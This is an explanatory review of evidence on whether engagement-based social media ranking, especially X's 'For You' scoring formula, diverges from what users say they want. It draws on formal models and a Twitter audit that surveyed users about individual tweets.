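# Engagement signals and users' stated preferences: evidence that a ranking proxy diverges from what people want

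## What feeds optimize and what divergence would mean

A social media feed is a list of posts that a platform selects and orders for one user. The simplest kind shows posts from the accounts the user follows, newest first. Many large platforms now use engagement-based ranking instead, in which a program predicts how likely the user is to react to each available post and puts the posts with the highest predictions at the top. The recorded reactions it predicts, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent, are called engagement signals. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) give two examples in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) predicted ten types of engagement with each tweet, including whether the user would stay on it for at least two minutes. According to reports from December 2021, TikTok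 predicted how long a user would watch a video and whether they would like or comment on it.

The order matters because people see so little of what a platform could show them. According to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*, the average X user sees 20 to 30 posts a day in the feed, and X chooses from thousands. Ideally it would choose the posts the user wants to see, but no platform can directly observe what a user wants. Platforms use engagement to judge interest because it is easy to measure, as Ziv Epstein, the first author of a study of X's feed, explains in Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*. Engagement here is the proxy, the quantity that the system optimizes, and it is meant to stand for the target, which is what users want to see.

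Goodhart's law is the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once someone makes it a target. A measure may track what people care about well enough under ordinary conditions but stop tracking it when a system searches for whatever scores highest.

A company may value engagement for its own sake, since platforms sell advertising against the time users spend on them. If advertising revenue were the only target, a feed full of posts that users dislike but cannot ignore might not be a failure. But platforms also present their feeds as a service to users, so it makes sense to test whether engagement reflects what users want. X, for example, describes its ranking model as working out which content is relevant to each person.

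### How a feed scores a post

X's "For You" feed is the best-documented case. When Twitter released part of its code in 2023, it became the first major platform to publish its formula for calculating engagement, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* X published the code of a new system in January 2026, but researchers told Engadget (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026) that it was of little use to anyone trying to understand the platform. A much larger release on 13 August 2026 included the parameters that weight the different signals, according to a TechCrunch report reproduced in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

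X (2026) sets out the procedure in the notes to its code. The system first gathers candidate posts, some from accounts that the user follows and some from the rest of the platform. A model then takes the user's history of likes, replies and shares and estimates, for each candidate, the probability that this user will take each of a list of actions. A second component multiplies every probability by a weight and adds up the results:

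Final score = Σ (weight_i × P(action_i))

Here P(action_i) is the predicted probability of action i, weight_i is a number that X sets, and Σ means the sum over all actions. The system sorts posts by score and keeps the top ones.

The notes to the May 2026 version list fifteen actions. Four of them are signs of displeasure: marking a post "not interested", reporting it, muting its author and blocking its author. These carry negative weights and push the post down. The table gives the main weights from the August release. The positive weights come from Hutchinson's *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (2026), and the negative ones from Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral*.

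| Predicted action | Approximate weight |
|---|---|
| Share by copying the link | +20 |
| Reply, quote, or share by direct message | +5 |
| Follow the author | +4 |
| Repost | +1 |
| Like | +0.5 |
| Block the author | −31 |
| Mark "not interested" | −43 |
| Mute the author | −59 |
| Report | −234 |

Suppose the model predicts a 20 percent chance that a user will like a friend's holiday photograph and a 1 percent chance that they will reply to it. With every other probability at zero, the photograph scores 0.5 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.15. A provocative post about politics has a 5 percent chance of a like, a 6 percent chance of a reply and a 0.02 percent chance of a report. It scores 0.5 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.06 − 234 × 0.0002, or about 0.28, and ranks above the photograph, although the user is four times as likely to like the photograph. The two posts would tie if the predicted chance of a report rose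 from 0.02 percent to about 0.075 percent.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* (2026), a code walkthrough, explains that these weights multiply the predicted probabilities that one viewer will take each action, not the number of likes or reports a post has already collected. Some readers of the code divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Rare actions also need large weights, because otherwise their tiny probabilities would hardly affect the score. Predicted viewing time is weighted similarly, at 0.004 per second, so 125 seconds add as much as a like predicted with certainty.

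X adjusts each post's score after adding up the weighted engagement predictions. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5 percent of its score and a third keeps 43.75 percent, while posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75 percent. Anyone who audits the live feed is therefore testing the engagement predictions and these adjustments together, and cannot attribute every fault in the feed to the weighted sum.

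The weights also change, so a finding about Twitter in early 2023 applies, strictly speaking, only to the weights used then. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* took the 2023 formula at face value and found that a reply counted for 27 retweets and a like for half a retweet, which makes a reply worth 54 likes. In August 2026 a reply was worth ten. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a user who reads each release, reports that the penalty for a predicted "not interested" went from about −43 in August to almost −56 in a later release. He also describes a new rule that ignores predicted replies to posts X has labelled as fishing for replies, though he could not confirm that the rule is in force. If it is, X already treats some replies as poor evidence of interest.

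### Revealed preference, stated preference and regret

The weighted sum includes no direct measure of whether the user wanted to see the post, so the system infers this from the user's behavior. Economists call a preference inferred this way a revealed preference. A shopper who keeps buying the same bread reveals a preference for it, and a user who keeps replying to a certain kind of post likewise reveals a preference for that kind. Milli and colleagues describe engagement-based ranking as optimizing for revealed preferences, and by this standard it does well. They point to randomized experiments at Twitter in which people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-ranked feed than with a feed of the newest posts.

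A stated preference is what a person says, when asked, that they want to see or value. The question can be about a single post, a type of post or a whole feed. Milli and colleagues asked people about single posts, specifically whether they wanted to see tweets like this one when they used Twitter.

Regret is a person's later judgment that they would rather not have seen something or spent time on it. It differs from the other two in its timing. Someone may want to watch a video, watch it to the end, and wish an hour later that they had gone to bed.

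Suppose a woman says she uses an app to keep up with her sister, spends forty minutes on it watching strangers argue, and afterwards wishes she had not. Her revealed preference favours the arguments, while her stated preference and her regret count against them. Stated preferences are also imperfect measurements of what people want, because people misjudge themselves and give answers that flatter them. A gap between engagement and survey answers is therefore direct evidence only that two measurements disagree. Treating the gap as a failure of engagement requires a further argument that, on the matter in question, the survey answers are closer to what people want.

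The line between behaviour and stated preference is also less sharp than the definitions suggest. A tap on "not interested" is recorded behaviour, but it is also a statement about what the person wants to see. X's formula therefore already includes a little stated preference, though only from users who tap the button and not from those who scroll past a post they dislike.

### Two claims about engagement ranking

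Critics of engagement ranking often claim both that it polarizes people and that it shows them what they do not want.

The first claim concerns a later effect on attitudes, usually affective polarization, which is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. The suspected mechanism is that the feed selects posts expressing out-group animosity, or hostility towards the political side a person does not belong to, and that people who read these posts gradually come to think worse of their opponents. Each step could fail; for example, people may see more hostile posts and feel briefly irritated without any lasting change of mind. The size of any lasting effect remains in dispute despite field experiments.

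The second claim concerns whether the proxy matches the target, meaning whether readers want the posts that appear in their feeds. Its truth doesn't depend on what happens to anyone's attitudes afterwards.

A committed partisan may enjoy attacks on the other party and say so. A feed that shows him these attacks gives him what he asks for, but it might also make him more hostile over the years. If it did, the first claim would be true in his case and the second false. Another user cannot help clicking on celebrity gossip but would much rather see none of it. A feed that keeps showing it to her doesn't give her what she wants, though it leaves her political views unchanged.

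The two claims also need different evidence. To test for polarization, researchers have to change people's feeds for weeks or months, measure their attitudes at the end, and separate the feed's effect from other influences on political feeling, such as elections, families and television. To test whether a feed matches what users want, they can show users posts and ask. A single study can do some of both if it keeps the results separate. Milli and colleagues asked how readers felt about their political opponents after reading each political tweet, and separately asked whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

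The question is whether comparing engagement ranking with what users say they want, value or regret shows that the proxy diverges from its target, without relying on the claim that feeds polarize people.

### Three senses of divergence

Divergence can mean several things, and a small example helps to distinguish them. A user follows accounts that have published six posts, and her feed has room for three. She rates each post +1 if she wants to see it, 0 if she does not care and −1 if she would rather not see it. The posts are ordered from oldest to newest.

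| Post | Political? | Predicted engagement | Her rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. News from a friend | No | 0.9 | +1 |
| 2. Insult aimed at a party | Yes | 0.8 | −1 |
| 3. Concert clip | No | 0.7 | +1 |
| 4. Explainer on a new law | Yes | 0.3 | +1 |
| 5. Weather notice | No | 0.2 | 0 |
| 6. Recycled joke | No | 0.1 | −1 |

Engagement ranking picks posts 1, 2 and 3, which have a mean rating of 0.33. The reverse-chronological baseline, which shows the newest posts from followed accounts, picks posts 4, 5 and 6, which have a mean rating of 0. The best possible feed is posts 1, 3 and 4, with a mean rating of 1.

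Optimizing the proxy creates a shortfall when it yields less of the target than another available ranking would. Engagement ranking falls short of the best feed by 0.67. But a platform could build the best feed only if it knew the user's ratings before she gave them, so any imperfect predictor would also fall short. A shortfall is more interesting when the better ranking is one a platform could run, such as one that predicts ratings from earlier survey answers.

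Partial divergence means that optimizing the proxy lowers the target relative to a baseline for some class of content. Among political posts, engagement ranking shows this user the insult, rated −1, while the newest-first feed shows the explainer, rated +1, so for politics the user would be better off with the feed that uses no prediction.

Overall divergence means that optimizing the proxy lowers the target across everything shown, again relative to a baseline. The example has no overall divergence, because engagement ranking leads by 0.33, but changing one rating would produce it. If the user had disliked the concert clip and rated it −1, the engagement feed would average −0.33 and fall below the baseline, even with the same engagement predictions.

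Overall divergence always implies a shortfall, because the baseline is itself an available ranking. Partial divergence does not establish overall divergence, and engagement ranking can also do better in every class of content but worse overall. Suppose political posts average 0 in the newest-first feed and 0.1 in the engagement feed, while other posts average 0.5 and 0.6. If politics makes up 20 percent of the first feed and 80 percent of the second, the overall averages are 0.4 and 0.2, so the engagement feed scores lower overall despite scoring higher in both classes. A study that reports only on political posts therefore does not show which feed scores higher overall.

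To compare results measured on different scales, studies often express such differences in standard deviations (SD), the typical spread of an outcome across cases. The three baseline ratings in the example, +1, 0 and −1, have an SD of about 0.82, so the lead of 0.33 is about 0.4 SD.

A newest-first feed is a weak baseline for judging a ranked feed because it doesn't try to predict what the user will like, so a ranked feed that does worse is a bad sign. It does reflect the user's choice of whom to follow, which helps separate what the ranking adds from what the user asked for. Milli and colleagues point out that this separation is incomplete. If a ranked feed contains angrier posts than the newest-first feed, the user may prefer the angrier posts from the people she follows but have no button to say so. Ruling that out requires asking her about the posts.

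## Why engagement can misreport what people want

Engagement may differ from what people want for four reasons. People may react to posts on impulse. A reaction may show that someone liked a post but not how much. The people who react most may be unlike everyone else, and creators may learn to produce whatever gets reactions. Researchers have built formal models of all four mechanisms. These models cannot show that real feeds diverge from what people want, but they show which assumptions would make feeds diverge and what a survey should find if those assumptions hold.

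### Impulse and the wish to stop

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, begin with a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest who empties the bowl may want more chips or may want the host to move the bowl elsewhere, and the host cannot tell which from the empty bowl. The platform in their model has the same problem. Its only goal is to make its users happy, so the argument does not depend on advertising, but the platform can observe only how long they stay.

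The model divides the user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts to the item on the screen. System 2 looks ahead, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as the user's actual preferences. The user goes through a stream of items one at a time, and four quantities determine what happens:

- v̄, the value of the content, is what an item is worth to system 2 on average while system 2 is still interested.
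- q, the span, is the probability after each item that system 2 wants to continue.
- p, the moreishness, is the probability that an item appeals to system 1. When it does, the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to leave.
- W is what the user would gain by spending the time for one item on something else.

A visit has two phases. The first lasts until system 2 has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v̄ − W. The user then leaves as soon as an item fails to appeal to system 1. This second phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average. Each of them costs W, since the user gets nothing from it and could have been doing something else. Adding the phases together gives the expected engagement T and the expected utility S:

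E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

E[S] = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to open the app, taking system 1's weakness into account. If a visit would leave the user worse off on average, she doesn't open it, and engagement and utility are both zero.

In a simplified example, a user wants to stop after one item (q = 0) but keeps scrolling with probability p after each one. She sees 1/(1 − p) items on average, which is 5 at p = 0.8 and 10 at p = 0.9. Engagement doubles, but she is worse off because she spends time on five more items she did not want. If the first item is worth 11 to her and W is 1, her net utility falls from 6 to 1.

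The next table applies the two equations to a user with a longer span, setting W = 1 and v̄ = 3.

| Content | Expected items per visit | Expected net utility |
|---|---|---|
| q = 0.5, p = 0 | 2 | 4 |
| q = 0.5, p = 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| q = 0.5, p = 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| q = 0.5, p = 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| q = 0.8, p = 0 | 5 | 10 |

The platform sees only the middle column, where two kinds of content both produce visits of five items, although one is worth ten times as much to the user as the other. If the platform makes its content more moreish, engagement rises steadily until p reaches 0.8, beyond which the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the level that maximizes engagement leaves the user with zero utility.

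Moreish content can still be good for people if its value rises too. Suppose v̄ is 3 + 2p instead of a constant 3, with q still at 0.5. Utility then rises from 4 to 5 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, and falls after that, reaching zero near p = 0.88. Engagement is therefore a good guide to utility only until p reaches 0.5.

Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the content with the most engagement can differ from the content with the most utility in only two ways. It may be more moreish, or it may have a longer span and a lower value, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. The second case can occur even when users don't act on impulse. If no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value, maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing utility. Under this model, then, whether engagement ranking serves users badly depends on the platform's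 content.

The model's most contestable assumption is that only system 2's preferences count toward a user's welfare. It gives no weight to any enjoyment system 1 gets from the second phase, so someone who thinks idle scrolling is a good way to spend an evening will find the losses in the table exaggerated. The model also assumes that users correctly estimate what a visit is worth to them. People who underestimate how easily they get drawn in would keep coming back after the visits stopped being worthwhile, so they could end up worse off than anyone in the model.

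*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) describes other formal work on temptation, which separates what tempts users from what serves their long-term interests. In this work too, a recommender can steer people towards options that engage them but leave them dissatisfied. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) belongs to this literature, which draws on older economic work about procrastination. Uğurel and Yabe themselves study suggestions of places to go. One of their rules accounts for the cost of getting there and suggests a place only if the user is sufficiently likely to benefit overall. On a feed, the equivalent of travel costs is the user's time. X's formula adds predicted viewing time to a post's score, whereas a similar rule would subtract the value of that time.

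### A click does not record how much

Users with perfect self-control could still get a poor feed because a click counts the same whether an item mildly amused them or delighted them. This problem arises in the model in *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024), which assumes that people always pick the option they value most.

In the model, the platform repeatedly shows a user two items, and she picks one or neither. Engagement is the number of times she picks something. Popular items have the same positive average value for everyone. A small share of users love niche items and everyone else mildly dislikes them, so the value of a niche item averages zero across users. If the enthusiasts make up 1 percent of users, a niche item is worth 99 to them and −1 to the rest. The platform does not know in advance who the enthusiasts are.

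Besbes and colleagues prove that if enthusiasts are rare enough, the platform maximizes engagement by always showing everyone two popular items. This is because finding an enthusiast can increase engagement only so much. With the value of popular items set at 1, users already pick something about 84 percent of the time. An enthusiast's rate can rise to at most 100 percent once she is found, even though the value she gets per round jumps from about 1.9 to about 99. To find her, the platform has to show niche items to many people who don't want them, losing some of their clicks.

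The alternative policy shows each user one popular and one niche item, then switches to showing only popular items once her choices suggest that she is not an enthusiast. The table compares this policy with showing only popular items from the start. The discount factor δ is the weight the platform puts on the next round relative to the current one, so a higher δ means a more patient platform.

| Discount factor δ | Change in engagement | Change in user utility |
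|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

A patient platform could therefore raise utility by half while giving up almost no engagement. The better policy uses only clicks, so a platform could run it without asking users what they want.

But the size of the gain depends heavily on the model's set-up. Nearly all of the average gain comes from a tiny group of users who each gain enormously, while most users are slightly worse off during the platform's experiments on them. Besbes and colleagues also ran simulations with less artificial distributions of taste, in which the platform had no prior knowledge of what anyone valued. The pattern held when few enough users valued niche items.

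A proxy can also omit whole aspects of what matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) gives the example of a feed whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Overall utility is the sum of the four, and limited attention caps the sum of their squares at 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. If the system starts from a newest-first or random feed with plenty of diversity and well-being, optimizing the proxy raises utility at first, but utility then levels off and falls quickly.

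The best feed has 5 units of each of the four attributes, for a total of 20. Maximizing only the two measured attributes produces about 7.1 units of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14. Some of the four goals belong to the designers or the community more than to any single user, but the pattern still matters for testing feeds because a proxy may help under light optimization and do harm under heavy optimization. A feed that compares favourably with a newest-first feed one year might not do so after the platform has optimized further.

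### The people who react most

The impulse and measurement models describe one user at a time. But many rankings pool reactions, so one person's clicks move an item up for other people. The most active users may also have unusual tastes. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) tested this in two experiments with people in the United States, reported in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*.

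In the first experiment, in May and June 2025, 432 participants saw lists of ten news items on vaccination, immigration, climate change and gender policies. They chose one item from each list to read, then reported whether they would like or share it on social media. About 50 percent of participants on the extreme left and 47 percent on the extreme right said they would, compared with 30 to 40 percent of moderates and centrists. Moving an item up one place in the list also made participants about 9 percent more likely to click on it.

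The second experiment had 1,534 participants, and each person's choices changed the order of the list for the people who came after. In the neutral version, everyone shared one list, and each click earned an item one point. In the other version, people on the left, in the centre and on the right had separate lists, and a click followed by a like or share earned 101 points. There, left- and right-leaning participants clicked about 20 percent more on extreme items from their own side, mostly in place of centrist news. Centrist items fell from an average position of 2.4 in the shared list to 5.5 in the list for right-leaning participants, where extreme-right items rose to 3.2.

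D'Ignazi and colleagues' explanation is that extreme users push items up the ranking with their likes and shares, and less extreme users then click on those items more because they are near the top. A platform that treats these clicks as evidence of preference is partly measuring the effect of its own ranking.

The experiment doesn't show the effect of rewarding likes and shares on its own, because it changed both that reward and whether the lists were separate. In simulations that varied them one at a time, separating the lists had the stronger effect. The "polarization" in the paper's title is the distance between what the left and the right click on, not affective polarization. Nobody asked the participants which items they wanted to see. The result also applies imperfectly to a feed like X's, which scores a post by the predicted reactions of the individual viewer. A few enthusiasts can't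 raise a post for everyone there as directly as they can in a popularity list, though they could still influence the ranking if the model learned mostly from people who react a lot.

### Creators who write for the metric

The discussion so far has treated the supply of posts as fixed. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) lets creators respond to the ranking. Each creator decides how much to invest in quality, which is expensive to produce and good for users, and in gaming tricks such as sensational headlines, which are cheap to produce and bad for users. Both increase engagement, but tricks increase it more for the same money. Users will not read a post that is worth less to them than reading nothing, so creators cannot rely on tricks alone.

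In the simplest version of the model, a post's engagement is its quality plus its tricks. The creator spends 1 on each unit of quality and a smaller amount, say 0.1, on each unit of tricks. For a user with a tolerance of 1, utility is a baseline, for example 1, plus the quality, minus the tricks. With 2.3 to spend, a creator can make a post with 2.3 units of quality and no tricks, which gets an engagement of 2.3 and gives the user a utility of 3.3. She can instead make a post with 2 units of quality and 3 of tricks. That post gives the user a utility of zero, but engagement ranking places it above the first because its engagement is 5.

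When all users are alike, creators in this model add just enough quality to keep readers from leaving, so posts with more tricks tend to have more quality too. If tricks become more expensive, creators use fewer of them and need less quality to make up for them, so the average quality that users consume falls.

Immorlica and colleagues also show that engagement ranking can leave users worse off than random recommendations. In the numerical example above, if the platform picks at random among acceptable posts, effort gains a creator nothing, so every creator publishes the post that takes no effort, and users get the baseline utility of 1. Under engagement ranking, creators compete by adding tricks that use up some or all of that baseline, and users get between 0 and 1. This would be overall divergence, though relative to a random feed instead of a newest-first one. The platform can also end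 up with less engagement than if it had ranked by quality, but platforms often cannot observe quality.

The empirical support for a link between quality and tricks is thin. Immorlica and colleagues looked for one in survey data that Milli and colleagues collected from Twitter users for their 2023 study. They used readers' ratings of the author's anger as a proxy for tricks and the number of likes as a proxy for quality. The correlation was 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the newest-first feed, and for non-political tweets in the newest-first feed it was indistinguishable from zero. Because likes are also an engagement signal, the same correlation would appear if angry tweets simply attracted more likes, whether or not they were any better.

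### Return visits as evidence of value

If behaviour during a visit is misleading, the decision to visit at all may be better evidence of what people want. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, system 2 alone makes that decision. Suppose again that q is 0.5 and v̄ is 3, but that users differ in what else they could be doing, with W spread evenly between 0 and 3. As p rises from 0 to 0.75, the average visit grows from 2 items to 5, which on its own would look like success, but the share of users who still find a visit worthwhile falls from 100 percent to 40 percent.

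In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) propose inferring value from return visits instead of engagement within a visit. If impulses fade quickly and satisfaction lasts, the timing of visits can distinguish them, because people who still visit more often weeks later are likely to have found their earlier visits worthwhile. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) relies on a similar assumption. In its model, a user visits more often when the value she gets from recommended items exceeds a natural rate of decay, and less often when it falls below that rate, until she eventually leaves.

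This reasoning fails when something other than value, such as habit, brings people back. Someone who opens an app every time she waits for a bus will return often, whatever she finds there. Kleinberg and colleagues leave habit out of their model but acknowledge that it may play a major role in overconsumption. They also note that people encounter a platform's content through links and embedded posts elsewhere, without deciding to visit the platform. In both cases, frequent visits would look like satisfaction.

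Combining several signals may make inferences about what people value less fragile. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) treats value as a hidden quantity that a platform must estimate from observed behaviour, and applies this method to millions of Twitter users. The designer first has to decide what counts as value, which behavioural data cannot determine.

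### When users choose by preference

But a recommender doesn't have to push people towards things they don't want. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, built a simulation in which the opposite happens. They wanted to explain why automated accounts that blindly follow YouTube's recommendations get increasingly extreme videos, while real people's browsing records suggest that recommendations are not the main route to such videos.

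The simulation has 600 users and 600 items divided into five topics from far left to far right. The extreme topics appeal strongly to a few users and hardly at all to the rest. At each step the recommender offers 20 items, based on what the ten most similar users have consumed. In the first simulation, users picked from these at random, much as an automated account would. Their recommendations became more extreme whichever topic they started with. For users who began with one far-right item, far-right content grew in 20 steps from about 13 percent of recommendations to about 17 percent.

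In the second simulation, users were more likely to pick the items they valued more. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compared the result with what the same users would have consumed without the recommender, choosing from the whole catalogue according to their preferences. Consumption of extreme topics never exceeded that level and on average was below it. Most users ignored the extreme items they were shown, and the recommender learned from that.

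*Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) later found something similar on real data. It measures how often recommenders suggest items with content warnings, such as those for gore or pornography, relative to each user's history. In both datasets, the personalized recommender amplified such items least and suggested fewer of them than the users' histories contained.

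Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compare their simulation to an existence proof. It uses one set of parameters and shows that an explanation is possible, not that it is correct for YouTube. They also assume that the simulated users choose content according to its value to them, which rules out impulsive choices. The simulation can therefore show what follows if behaviour reveals preference, but not whether it does. A comparison with users' own histories has the same weakness, because those histories may contain things that people regret.

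The simulation does weaken evidence against platforms when that evidence comes from automated accounts. An automated account has no preferences, so it cannot show whether a feed gives people what they want. Researchers have to study people for that, and when people may choose content on impulse, researchers have to ask them what they want.

### What surveys should find

If impulse is the main problem, people should report spending more time on a platform than they wanted to. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the excess is p/(1 − p) items per visit, where p is the persistence of system 1. Satisfaction should also eventually fall as visits get longer if p is greater than q, the persistence of system 2, and eventually rise if q is greater. The gap between what people do and what they say they want should be wider where they act automatically. Agan and colleagues make this comparison in an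 audit described later. Low regret doesn't prove that a platform is good, since a person who has given up on an app doesn't regret any time on it.

If engagement misreports what people want because it is a crude measure, people would feel little regret and have no general wish to have stopped earlier. Their answers to a yes-or-no question about whether they wanted to see a post might match their clicks almost perfectly. Researchers would detect the problem only if they asked how much each post was worth and found large differences between posts with the same engagement. Even these ratings would miss part of the problem, because people can't rate niche posts that the feed never showed them.

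If the users who engage most are unrepresentative and skew the ranking, the feed should match the stated preferences of people who often like and share posts better than those of people who mostly read. Researchers would have to compare these two groups to detect the effect. A survey that recruits mainly active users would then find a smaller gap between the feed and stated preferences than most users experience.

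As creators adapt to a new signal that a platform rewards, users should find the posts worse over time. The newest-first feed should get worse too, because it shows posts by the same creators as the engagement-ranked feed. A study that compares the two feeds at a single moment would therefore underestimate the harm, and could find no difference between them even if engagement ranking had made both worse.

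If people mostly choose by preference, as in Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' second simulation, engagement and survey answers should largely agree. Users who say they don't want extreme posts should seldom engage with them, and the recommender should show them fewer such posts as it learns. If a feed kept showing people posts they engaged with but said they did not want, that would be evidence against this account.

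## The Twitter audit that asked users about each post

Milli and colleagues looked for posts of this kind on Twitter (now X) in February 2023. For each of 806 users, they collected the tweets that the engagement-ranked feed would have shown and the newest tweets from accounts the user followed, then asked the user about each tweet. *PNAS Nexus* published the audit in March 2025.

### Separating the ranking from the user's choices

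Tweets that express strong emotion or attack the other political side tend to get more engagement, but this doesn't show that engagement ranking promotes them. Someone who follows angry commentators will see angry tweets however the feed is ordered.

Auditors can separate the effect of ranking from the effect of whom a user follows by comparing the user's ranked and newest-first feeds. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) made this comparison and found that Twitter's ranking selected more emotional tweets than the newest-first feed contained. The ranking therefore added emotion beyond what the user's choice of accounts would produce, but this result doesn't show that the user objects.

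A woman who follows a football journalist may enjoy the angry threads about referees that the ranked feed puts at the top, or she may find them tiresome and read them anyway. Her clicks may be the same in both cases, so researchers have to ask her whether she wants to see those threads.

Milli and colleagues asked users about individual tweets. They reasoned that if people mostly engage with what they say they want, users should rate an engagement-ranked feed higher than a newest-first feed. If they don't, what people engage with differs from what they say they want in at least some cases.

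### How the audit worked

The participants came from CloudResearch Connect, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They were US adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Each installed a Chrome extension that copied the first ten tweets of the engagement-ranked feed while a cover over the page kept the participant from reading them. At the same time, the researchers requested the ten newest tweets from the accounts the participant followed. They left out advertisements and private tweets.

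Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in a random order that mixed the two feeds. The feeds shared 2.35 tweets on average, so a participant usually saw about 18 different tweets, plus any that these quoted or replied to. The survey took around half an hour and paid $10. People could take part once in each of four waves, and the 806 participants produced 1,730 usable surveys.

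For every tweet, participants rated how angry, sad, anxious and happy the author seemed and how much of each emotion they felt themselves. They also judged whether the tweet was about a political or social issue. If it was, they rated it from far left to far right, said whether it made them feel better or worse about people on each side, and judged whether it expressed hostility towards the opposing side. The last question, about value, referred to the times when participants used Twitter: "do you want to be shown tweets like [@author-handle]'s tweet?" Participants could answer yes, indifferent or no, which Milli and colleagues scored as +1, 0 and −1.

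They registered 26 outcomes and their method of analysis in advance, which limits how freely they could pick out flattering results afterwards. Four of their five hypotheses concerned emotion, partisanship, hostility and feelings about the other side, and the fifth concerned readers' moods. They made no prediction about the value question and registered it as an open research question. With 26 tests, one or two would probably pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance, so they corrected for the number of tests. Every result that passed the threshold remained significant after the correction.

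Milli and colleagues averaged each participant's answers for each feed, subtracted the newest-first average from the engagement average, and averaged these differences across participants. They report the results in standard deviations (SDs) of participants' averages in the newest-first feed. For the value question, one SD is about 0.36 points on the scale from −1 to +1. For the questions asked only about political tweets, they counted non-political tweets as zero.

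### What the engagement feed selected

Tweets in the engagement feed were more partisan and contained more out-group animosity than those in the newest-first feed (both +0.24 SD). The largest difference was in authors' expressed anger, which was 0.47 SD higher across all tweets and 0.75 SD higher among political tweets. Their expressed sadness and anxiety were each a little over 0.2 SD higher, and their expressed happiness hardly differed.

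In percentage terms, participants saw anger in 62 percent of the political tweets in the engagement feed and 52 percent of those in the newest-first feed. For out-group animosity, the figures were 44 and 37 percent. The number of political tweets was much the same in both feeds, so the difference comes mainly from which political tweets Twitter chose.

Readers felt worse about the other political side after reading tweets from the engagement feed (−0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own (+0.08 SD). These are reactions to single tweets, recorded moments after reading, and they may not last. A field experiment by Guess and colleagues found no significant effect of feed ranking on affective polarization over several months.

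The engagement feed raised readers' anger by 0.27 SD, happiness and anxiety by 0.12 SD each, and sadness by 0.09 SD. In their only hypothesis that failed, Milli and colleagues had predicted that the feed would leave people happier and less angry, reasoning that platforms test their rankings for whether users come back.

Readers' own politics may affect whether they judge a tweet to be hostile or partisan. As a check, Milli and colleagues put the same questions about the tweets to GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI, and got usable answers for 24,998 of the 28,301 tweets. The results were close to those from human readers, with partisanship up by 0.19 SD, animosity by 0.25 and anger by 0.55. Among political tweets, the increase in anger was 1.47 SD using GPT-4's labels, about twice the human figure. GPT-4 has biases of its own and was given only the text, without pictures or links, but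 it is unlikely to share each participant's particular biases. The check supports the findings about what the tweets contained, but not those about what people wanted, since only the participants could answer that.

### Whether users wanted it

The answers to the value question were as follows.

| | Newest-first feed | Engagement feed |
|---|---|---|
| All tweets: wanted | 62.6% | 64.8% |
| All tweets: indifferent | 24.0% | 21.9% |
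| All tweets: not wanted | 13.4% | 13.3% |
| Political tweets: wanted | 59.8% | 55.7% |
| Political tweets: indifferent | 24.0% | 22.4% |
| Political tweets: not wanted | 16.2% | 22.0% |

Over all tweets, the engagement feed did slightly better, by 0.06 SD, or about one extra wanted tweet in every 46. Among political tweets, it did worse by 0.18 SD, including about one extra unwanted tweet in every 17.

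This is partial divergence as defined earlier. For political content, Twitter's engagement ranking gave people less of what they said they wanted than a newest-first feed, which uses no prediction. There was no overall divergence, because the engagement feed did slightly better across all the tweets shown, so ratings of the non-political tweets must have risen. The published averages imply that between a fifth and a quarter of the tweets were political, and that ratings of the rest rose by roughly 0.05 points while ratings of political tweets fell by 0.065. If those averages held for everyone, the newest-first feed would be better overall for a user whose feed was around half political. This is an extrapolation, but it illustrates how the absence of overall divergence may depend on how much politics a person sees.

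By their own account, users were only slightly happier with the engagement feed than with the chronological one, even though it draws on their whole history of reactions and people spend more time on Twitter with it. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), a separate audit of Twitter, similarly reports that people assigned to the algorithmic timeline used the platform more than those assigned to the chronological one but were no more satisfied with it, with average scores of 3.21 and 3.23. That comparison was exploratory and concerned the whole experience instead of single tweets.

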